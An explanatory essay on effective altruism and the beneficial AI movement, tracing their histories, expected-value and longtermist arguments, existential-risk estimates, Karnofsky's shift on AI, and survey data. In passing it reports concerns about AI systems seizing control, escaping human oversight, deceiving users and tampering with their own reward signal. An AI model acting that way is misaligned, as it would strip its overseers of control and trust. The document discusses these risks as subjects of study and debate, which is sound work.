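# Effective Altruism, the Beneficial AI Movement and Their Views of AI's Future

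## What effective altruism and the beneficial AI movement are

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and then try to do it. It took shape in the late 2000s among charity researchers in the United States and philosophers at Oxford, and at first it dealt mainly with poverty and disease in poor countries. The beneficial AI movement is a looser group of researchers, donors and campaigners who think that artificial intelligence (AI) may match human abilities this century, and that a good outcome will take deliberate work. The physicist Max Tegmark popularised the name in 2017. The two movements share many people and some money, but some people belong to only one of them.

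### Where effective altruism came from

The American branch of effective altruism began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. *Our Story*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, says they rarely found useful public information about what charities did and whether it worked, and the private foundations they approached refused to share their findings. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began to evaluate charities full-time.

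Effective altruism at Oxford began with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument, which he had made since the 1970s, that people in rich countries ought to give much more to people in severe need. Persuaded by this argument, the philosopher Toby Ord decided in 2009 to give away a large part of his income. He then launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members promise to give at least 10 percent of their income, for life, to the organisations that can use it best. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community* puts their number at 11,207.

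In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which applies the same thinking to careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life. At first it strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Since about 2015 it has preferred direct work in research, advocacy and policy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*. The two Oxford groups also needed a joint legal body. According to doc.surf's *effective altruism*, they voted in 2011 to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism", and the phrase gradually spread to the whole movement.

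### Expected value and the choice of causes

The movement's main tool is ordinary decision theory, which Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) introduces with the example of a donor deciding where to give £100. For each option, the donor lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products to get the option's expected value. The donor then picks the option with the highest expected value.

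GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) shows the method applied to a recent grant. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million, its largest grant so far, for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, because without the grant the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would have bought some nets itself. Each additional net therefore costs about $6. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every 690 additional nets, at a cost of about $4,100 per death averted.

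The figure of 67,000 is a best guess based on other estimates, several of which appear in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. Without nets, malaria would kill about 0.88 percent of children under five in these areas every year. A year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 percent, depending on the place. As nets wear out, the share of infants who sleep under one falls from over 80 percent just after a distribution to around 50 percent two years later. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and its minimum for funding is 6 times. But the 25th percentile in its sensitivity analysis is 5.4 times, so at least a quarter of the modelled cases fall below that minimum.

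Now suppose that a donor could instead put the $276 million into a vaccine project with a 5 percent chance of averting 2 million deaths and a 95 percent chance of averting none. (The numbers are invented.) The expected value is 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000 deaths averted, which is more than the nets would avert. A donor who goes by expected value alone will choose the vaccine, knowing that it will probably fail. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from 80,000 Hours, calls this the "hits-based approach" and compares it to a venture capitalist backing ten companies in the hope that one succeeds hugely. The arithmetic is the same for nets and long shots, but the estimate for nets has better evidence. It draws on field studies and surveys, while the 5 percent would have to come from somebody's judgement.

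Effective altruists also compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, before they look at particular projects. They call this cause prioritisation. The usual test has three parts: scale (how much harm the problem does), neglectedness (how little money and work already go to it) and tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability). According to *A framework for comparing global problems*, the test came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that started within GiveWell. Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

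The three parts multiply, and the reason is easiest to see with each one written as a ratio:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent on a problem that receives $10 million, but by only 0.1 percent on one that receives $1 billion. If the two problems are equally large and tractable, the money does a hundred times more good on the neglected one. This comparison assumes diminishing returns, and 80,000 Hours gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since funded most of those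 opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

By this test, a very large and very neglected problem can deserve work even if it looks hard to solve. The movement began to consider AI risk on these grounds.

### Longtermism and existential risk

The size of a problem depends on whose lives count. GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014) described a popular idea among effective altruists that most of the people anyone can help are not yet born. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one.

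An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition therefore includes some futures in which humanity survives. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) quotes examples from MacAskill, including authoritarian rulers who use surveillance and AI to fix their ideology in place for all time. A disaster that kills millions falls outside the definition if the survivors can rebuild. MacAskill counts climate change as an existential threat only in an extreme form that would end agriculture.

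Longtermists may prefer to help future people in ways other than reducing existential threats. GiveWell's post lists economic development, technological innovation and better values among the options. MIT Technology Review treats longtermism more narrowly, as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems.

Not all effective altruists are longtermists in their giving, and the label "effective altruism" is a poor guide to what a given member or organisation works on. Members of Giving What We Can gave 48 percent of their 2025 pledge donations to global health and wellbeing, 14 percent to reducing global catastrophic risks and 12 percent to animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2026) paid $212 million of the Congo grant and raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. 80,000 Hours, however, thought it plausible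 that companies would build AI of human-level generality by 2030, and decided in 2025 to concentrate on making its arrival go well.

### Tegmark's three camps

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) sorted experts' views on advanced AI by when, if ever, they expect machines to match people at every intellectual task, and by whether they think this will be good for humanity. A machine that matches people at every intellectual task is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them at almost every one is called a superintelligence.

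Digital utopians expect AGI, most of them within twenty to a hundred years, and think it will almost certainly turn out well. Tegmark's main example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued at a party in 2015 that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let digital minds be free. Page worried mainly that fear of AI would delay this future or lead to military control of the technology.

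Techno-sceptics are equally unworried, but because they think AGI is so hard to build that it is hundreds of years away. Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 percent sure that AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime, and declined to lower the figure to 99 percent when Tegmark suggested it.

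Members of the beneficial AI movement think that AGI may well come this century and that its effects could be good or bad. Tegmark introduces them through Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who reasoned that a good outcome depends on answering very hard questions and that researchers should therefore start early. In an interview that Davey published for the Future of Life Institute (*Transcript*, 2017), the nonprofit that Tegmark helped found in 2014, Tegmark said that people may not need some answers for thirty years, but that finding them may take that long. His chart also has a corner for "Luddites", who are convinced that the outcome will be bad and oppose AI altogether.

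Many of the hard questions concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its developers or users intend. Tegmark asked how a machine could learn human goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grew more intelligent. He also raised the political question of whose goals these should be, but left it open. According to sive.rs' reading notes on his book *Life 3.0*, he thinks AI could harm people without malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill in the valley without hating the ants.

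Tegmark's scheme is biased toward his own camp, which he presents on his chart as the sensible middle between complacency and despair.

### How the movements overlap and differ

The guests at the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico included Ord and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work on threats to humanity shaped longtermism. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the institute, paid for the conference and gave money to older AI risk research. Effective altruists have also gone to work at the leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of them chose AI safety because they fear that advanced systems will not keep following human instructions and values. This fear of losing control is the main belief the two movements share.

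Effective altruists and the beneficial AI movement come to focus on AI in different ways. An effective altruist compares AI with malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and should in principle switch causes if other funders enter the field and an extra dollar does more good elsewhere. The beneficial AI movement works only on AI. The founders of the Future of Life Institute discussed biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change at their first meeting, but they settled on AI, and the campaign that followed did not depend on ranking AI against causes such as malaria.

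The case for AI safety research does not depend on utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. If AGI may arrive within decades and could end in disaster, then anyone who cares about people now alive, or only about their own children, has a reason to want safety research. Tegmark also told his interviewer that humanity would fail in its responsibility if it died out and forfeited billions of years of flourishing life. This is close to what longtermists say, but his case for research does not depend on it.

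The two groups also drew on different professions. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of Tegmark's book, describes the AI safety milieu as made up of science popularisers, mostly physicists, and some wealthy industrialists. Impett grants that AI researchers took part, but the movement did not start among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories.

A third group, the rationalists, overlaps with both. They are an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and they study how people can reason better, especially about probabilities and their own biases. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI years before most academics took them seriously. Tegmark names him among a handful of independent thinkers whose research on the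 subject had little effect on mainstream AI. Their effect on effective altruism was much greater. According to MIT Technology Review, MIRI's early research was one of the movement's sources, along with Singer's ethics and evidence-based philanthropy. Concern about AI was therefore part of the movement almost from the start, even while most of the money went to global health. Being a rationalist, however, requires no pledge or commitment to altruism.

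### AI safety and AI ethics

Some of AI's most active critics do not fit Tegmark's scheme. A researcher may agree with the techno-sceptics that AGI is far off and still believe that AI does serious harm today. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that it is "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good requires work on AGI.

Researchers of this kind belong to AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. AI safety covers research and policy that aim to prevent severe harm from AI. Both terms also name communities. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic and existential risk, while people in AI ethics work mainly on harms already happening. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of their disagreement to whether they think developers will one day be able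 to build agents that nobody can control. People in AI safety generally expect this, while people in AI ethics consider it negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The paper also finds that the two groups have different values. Safety researchers tend to favor protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. This description of safety researchers fits effective altruists better than it fits everyone who accepts Tegmark's argument.

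The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are misleading because the two subjects overlap. Longtermism is a position in ethics, and a biased system that police use is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. A hiring program that learns to reject qualified women causes a kind of harm central to AI ethics, but it also fails to do what its developers intended, which is what misalignment means. Bristow and colleagues object that "misalignment" is a euphemism for such a case, but they do not dispute that the word applies.

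Tegmark's own agenda also includes near-term questions. MIT's *Hands on the Wheel* lists some of them, including how to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and how to automate work without leaving people short of income or purpose. He saw such work as preparation for superintelligence, since engineers who cannot build a laptop that does what its owner wants have little hope of building a superintelligence that does. People in both communities also want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals for it, and suspect that technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously.

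## How effective altruists came to rank AI among their first causes

In 2015, when effective altruists were first surveyed about causes, global health and poverty ranked well above every other cause. By 2024, AI risk had caught up. Nick Bostrom published the main argument behind this change in 2003, before the movement existed. By 2007, people who would later join effective altruism were trying to persuade GiveWell's founders of it, at first without success.

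### The argument from future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many people could one day exist. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10^10 people around each star, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than 10^13 (ten trillion) possible lives. Bostrom's estimate was much larger, at 10^29 lives a second, for a civilisation of simulated minds running on computers.

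Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is one percent of that time.

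In 2013 Bostrom made the same point without space travel or simulated minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years, there will be 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. For comparison, GiveWell's largest grant should avert about 67,000 deaths.

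Critics mostly dispute the assumptions behind the calculation rather than the multiplication itself. One assumption is that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. Another is that people can lower the risk and can tell whether a given project lowers or raises it.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) developed the argument in more detail in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that effects more than about a century away matter most in the biggest decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. The effects of most actions may fade or become unpredictable long before then, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions tend to last once they arise. Extinction is the clearest case. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, whether it seized power or a dictator handed power to it, because software can copy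 itself and does not grow old.

They then compared the value of $100 spent in different ways, using three estimates of how many people are still to come. Thornley explains in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that the lowest estimate follows from just a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years (10^7 centuries), with 10^10 lives in each century, since 0.001 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^14 expected lives. The table shows the lives saved per $100 on each estimate, counting only people saved in the near future for malaria nets.

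| Use of the money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, nets do far more good than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic preparation. Only AI safety still does more good than nets, by a factor of 4,000. This partly explains why longtermists so often prioritize AI.

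But the AI row also has the weakest evidence behind it. The asteroid estimate draws on telescope surveys and known costs, while Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They started from surveys in which the median respondent put the risk of a catastrophe at about 5 percent, and lowered this to 0.1 percent to be cautious. They then estimated that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1 percent of that risk. This would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 10^9 lives if 10^14 are to come, or 100 lives for each $100. If both the risk and the share removed were 0.001 percent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious.

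They also argue that people ought to act on these comparisons, even people who reject the view that only consequences matter. They think a person should choose one of the best options available when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action violates no serious moral constraint. Redirecting a donation from one charity to another meets these conditions fairly easily, but it is less clear that giving up much more of one's income does.

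### What if the danger never passes?

Longtermists often give high estimates of existential risk, and usually assume that high estimates help their case. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions two estimates for this century, 1 in 6 and nearly 1 in 5. The philosopher, David Thorstad, argued in *High risk, low reward* that such estimates usually weaken the case and may ruin it.

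His simplest model, which he took from Toby Ord, assumes that every century of human survival has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century, a 0.64 chance of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … is 4, so the expected future is four centuries long. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, changes the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, a gain of one century.

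With a risk of 1 percent, the expected future grows from 99 centuries to 100, again a gain of one. For any constant risk r, the expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries before the change and 1/r after it, so the gain is always one century. Removing a tenth of the risk adds a tenth of a century.

One century of ten billion lives is a lot, but not astronomical. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk in every century, getting through this one is worth five centuries of ten billion lives each. The $1 billion then saves 50 billion ÷ 100,000 = 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice as many as nets save, whereas the original calculation gave at least 4,000 times as many.

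The result changes somewhat if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing this century's risk is worth 5 times the value of the first century when the risk is 20 percent, and 100 times when it is 1 percent. The increase is therefore smaller for pessimists, who think the risk is high. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the increase as modest at current estimates of risk.

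Longtermists can avoid this problem by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries after surviving this one, so eliminating this century's risk adds an expected 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 centuries. The gain depends heavily on how soon the danger passes. If risk stays at 20 percent for ten centuries before falling, the gain drops to about 270 centuries, and if it stays there for fifty, the gain is barely above one century.

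Risk might fall so far and so soon because people grow wiser about their own technology, become rich enough to pay for safety, or spread to other planets so that no single disaster reaches everyone. Thorstad examined three arguments for the hypothesis and found none convincing. A well-controlled superintelligence might also contain other dangers for as long as civilisation lasts, but that is speculation too, and it assumes that the hardest problem in AI safety has already been solved.

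One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, pointed out that even a constant risk of 0.01 percent per century makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible, and found this absurd. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of lasting a billion years very high or very low.

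I think many longtermists would say the better reply is that nobody should be certain of either model. Someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that the danger is temporary, as described above, must still value removing this century's risk at about 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 centuries. Thorstad has therefore shown that nearly all of the astronomical value of reducing existential risk comes from one hypothesis about the distant future, for which there is little evidence, but he has not shown that reducing the risk has little value.

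### Very small probabilities

Someone suspicious of this may doubt expected value itself. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always prefers such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

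One of their two answers is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit, where each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but offers a much larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who wants to avoid this must at some point refuse a slightly lower probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes, which looks far too timid.

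The other answer is that the probabilities may not be so small. People who wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive are not considered fanatical, though the risk of death is about one in a million. If spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, that chance is ten times larger than the risk on the drive. This argument works for a government or a very large foundation, but less well for an individual, since a $10,000 gift at the same rate lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that people's intuitions about such tiny numbers are unreliable, and tentatively conclude that the objection fails.

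The objection applies to AI only if the risk is tiny, and most people who work on the problem think it is not.

### Ord's estimates and the case from people now alive

Toby Ord gave the best-known figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He attributed more than half of this risk, about 1 in 10, to AI that does not share human values. He gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid strike 1 in a million. Ord assumed that humanity will recognize the danger and respond, and thought the total would be about twice as high otherwise.

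Ord warned that his numbers were only meant to be the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an admiring forum post, doubts that anyone can know even that much and questions what his 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions people misusing powerful AI and a slow drift of power from people to machines. If his estimate leaves out the last two, he may think the total risk from AI is higher.

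If we count only people now alive, a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone would mean 400 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8 billion). This argument doesn't require estimates of future population or the assumption that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high extinction risk that will later fall.

For people who count only the living, whether AI ranks ahead of malaria depends on what the money can achieve. Suppose again that $1 billion prevents 1 percent of catastrophes. If the risk is 5 percent, the money averts 4 million expected deaths at $250 each, far cheaper than the roughly $4,100 per death in GiveWell's Congo grant. If the risk is the cautious 0.1 percent that Greaves and MacAskill used, it averts 80,000 at $12,500 each, and malaria nets are the better buy. The cost per death is equal at a risk of about 0.3 percent. The ranking is therefore much more sensitive to the risk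 estimate for people who count only the living than for longtermists, who get the same answer even if their estimate is off by a factor of a thousand.

Bostrom had considered this narrower view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he thought roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing existential risk was very important but did not override every other concern. He also noted that the view can favour developing technology faster. If advanced technology could halt ageing, some people now alive might live vastly longer, but only if it arrived before they died. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has to consider how many of them would die waiting for the technology, as well as the danger of rushing it.

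Because the break-even point is near 0.3 percent, the choice of forecast matters a good deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events over months or a few years. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed each other's minds.

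The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and the institute has since scored its short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This counts against relying on the superforecasters' low figure, though not decisively. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve may still be right that it will not kill everyone, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk.

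### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Arguments like these had little effect on large donors until Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, accepted a version of them after years of resistance. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) outlines how this happened, and a longer Open Philanthropy memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details.

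Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year GiveWell began, from people around Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He found it fascinating and could see the logic. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still did not think the institute was a good choice for donors.

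Karnofsky (2012) explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. The institute hoped to work out a theory of how to give a powerful AI goals that matched human wishes, so that whoever built the first one could build it safely. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if a hundred brilliant people had checked such a theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

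Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, like nearly all software at the time, and believed that a tool would have no reason to deceive its users. He feared that the institute's focus on agents might even increase the danger.

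Karnofsky also objected that the institute had achieved little and showed several signs of being an ineffective organisation. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, largely accepted this criticism of its past competence. Some supporters argued that, given the stakes, even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning and noted that the institute's leading figures seemed to reject it too. He still called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to look into it further.

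Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he didn't find the counterarguments he had expected. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing those concerns. Then, in 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent system might escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought its message was very close to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky came across no AI researcher who used his distinction between tools and agents to argue against the book. A conference on AI risk in early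 2015 finally convinced him.

Karnofsky also gave smaller reasons in his Open Philanthropy memo. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. He also came to think better of effective altruists, whom he had once considered prone to overestimate what they could achieve. He found that the most serious of them generally argued that the key scenarios had at least a 1 percent or 10 percent chance, rather than relying on tiny probabilities. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a minor part. One of his housemates was Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

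By 2015 Karnofsky worried that he was too late, because the attention that had persuaded him might also have brought in enough other donors. A review of the field convinced him otherwise, and in May 2016 he announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such systems would arrive within twenty years, and assessed AI by the usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

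He thought the problem exceptionally important because misuse or an accident could be catastrophic for the whole world, though he guessed that the overall likelihood of a catastrophic accident was not high. Very few people worked on the problem, and most organisations devoted to it had ties to effective altruism. His main reservation had long been tractability, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be useless. This now worried him less because transformative AI might come within twenty years, soon enough that existing methods could still be relevant, and because researchers had identified problems that people could already work on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. He warned that publicity could produce exaggerated media stories and bad regulation. The commitment at first was mainly senior staff time, and the large grants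 came later.

Like Bostrom, Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value, but he relied on a 10 percent chance in twenty years rather than on 10^16 future lives, and he looked for useful work before he committed himself. The weak point in his reasoning is how much he inferred from the experts' silence. In 2012 he took their lack of interest as a sign that the institute was probably wrong, and by 2015 he took it to mean that they had not thought about the question. The second reading was better informed, because by then he had talked to some of them. But an argument can be wrong even if a field has no good answer to it, and he said himself that much of his reasoning was highly debatable.

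### What members of the movement think

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, tracks members' views through the EA Survey. People choose whether to answer, so the respondents are not a random sample. In 2024, about 1,850 respondents rated causes on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority".

AI risk and global health tied for first place among survey respondents. About 70 percent considered each a top or near-top priority, with 35 percent calling AI risk a top priority and 30 percent global health. Biosecurity was close behind, although only 15 percent called it a top priority. Animal welfare was among the leading causes for the first time. Support for most causes rose until 2020, when many peaked. Since 2022, only AI risk and animal welfare have gained support.

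Respondents' level of engagement with the movement predicted their priorities better than their age, ethnicity, gender, student status or the year they joined. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9 percent to longtermist causes and 29.6 percent to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 percent and 45.8 percent. Men gave slightly more to longtermist causes, and women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did. The survey cannot show whether involvement turns people towards AI, or whether people who already worry about AI are more likely to find jobs in the movement and stay.

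The survey also gives some evidence of how many members rely on the argument from future generations. On average, respondents were neutral about the claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most, but one group agreed and another disagreed. Those who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher. A commenter objected that many members expect dangerous AI within ten years and need no longtermism to worry about it. The researchers replied that respondents who prioritised AI gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category. But that category's label included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about people now alive would also have put AI there. It is better evidence that people who agreed with the explicit claim about the long-term future rated AI risk higher, though some of them may still have had other reasons.

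AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, found less enthusiasm in its own 2024 survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. Around 30 percent thought the shift towards longtermist causes was good, and around 35 percent did not. About 25 percent wanted such causes to be the movement's main focus, while about 45 percent did not. Respondents found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. When they guessed how others would answer, they greatly overestimated the enthusiasm for longtermism.

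A researcher from the EA Survey publicly disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism, and said that the movement was divided. AE Studio suggested that its sample was different because it included only active effective altruists. The researcher replied that more than 500 of the EA Survey's respondents worked at effective altruist organisations and more than 800 did direct work on a cause, and that both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity first.

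Wording explains part of the gap. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent can call every cause promising. "Promising" may also suggest something new and undeveloped. The EA Survey asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, which forces more of a choice. Whether a shift was good is a separate question, since a person may support AI safety and still regret what the shift did to the movement. AE Studio's team said they had hoped to find more support for longtermism, and that they would give the EA Survey more weight in decisions about priorities.

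The EA Survey is the better guide to how effective altruists rank causes, because its sample is larger and its question more direct. AE Studio's most interesting finding is that many active members seem to overestimate how keen their colleagues are on longtermism, which would make doubters less likely to speak up.

### Two histories

Effective altruists usually say they came to prioritize AI by following the evidence. In this account, they began with malaria and poverty, came across an argument for AI risk, resisted it, and accepted it when their objections failed. Karnofsky's career fits this account well.

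Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued in 2023 that effective altruism's inner core had focused on AI and existential risk from the beginning, rather than converting to these causes later. In her account, this core pursued the programme of Bostrom and Yudkowsky while the movement presented global poverty to the public and new recruits. Anyone could read about the core's agenda on the movement's websites, but outsiders assumed that the public message represented the whole movement. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace a similar lineage with their acronym TESCREAL.

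Karnofsky's memo supports part of this. The people who told him about AI in 2007 already believed that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good, and they directed him to *Astronomical Waste*. He called them "pre-effective-altruists" because the term "effective altruism" did not yet exist and altruism did not seem to be their central concern. This part of the movement worried about AI before it adopted a charitable identity. The engagement gap in the EA Survey also fits Gleiberman's view that the movement's core cares more about AI than newcomers do.

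Her account works much less well for GiveWell. Its co-founder declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2010 and again in 2012, publicly and in detail, and said what would change his mind. Someone using poverty relief as a front for AI safety would probably not have done that. GiveWell also still makes its largest grants for malaria nets, so its poverty work was not for show. The engagement gap could also arise because people become more convinced about AI the longer they spend with the arguments, or because those who disagree gradually leave.

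The evidence best fits two groups with different origins that gradually merged. One had cared about AI from the start, and the other came to care about it between about 2013 and 2016. Gleiberman is right that people who joined to fight poverty could easily have misjudged what many of the movement's most committed members cared about. The priority given to AI has since become obvious. In an October 2025 essay, William MacAskill urged effective altruists to make the transition to a world with AGI a central mission, alongside their older causes. He also urged them to look beyond the usual problems of AI safety to questions such as the welfare of digital minds and the concentration of power.

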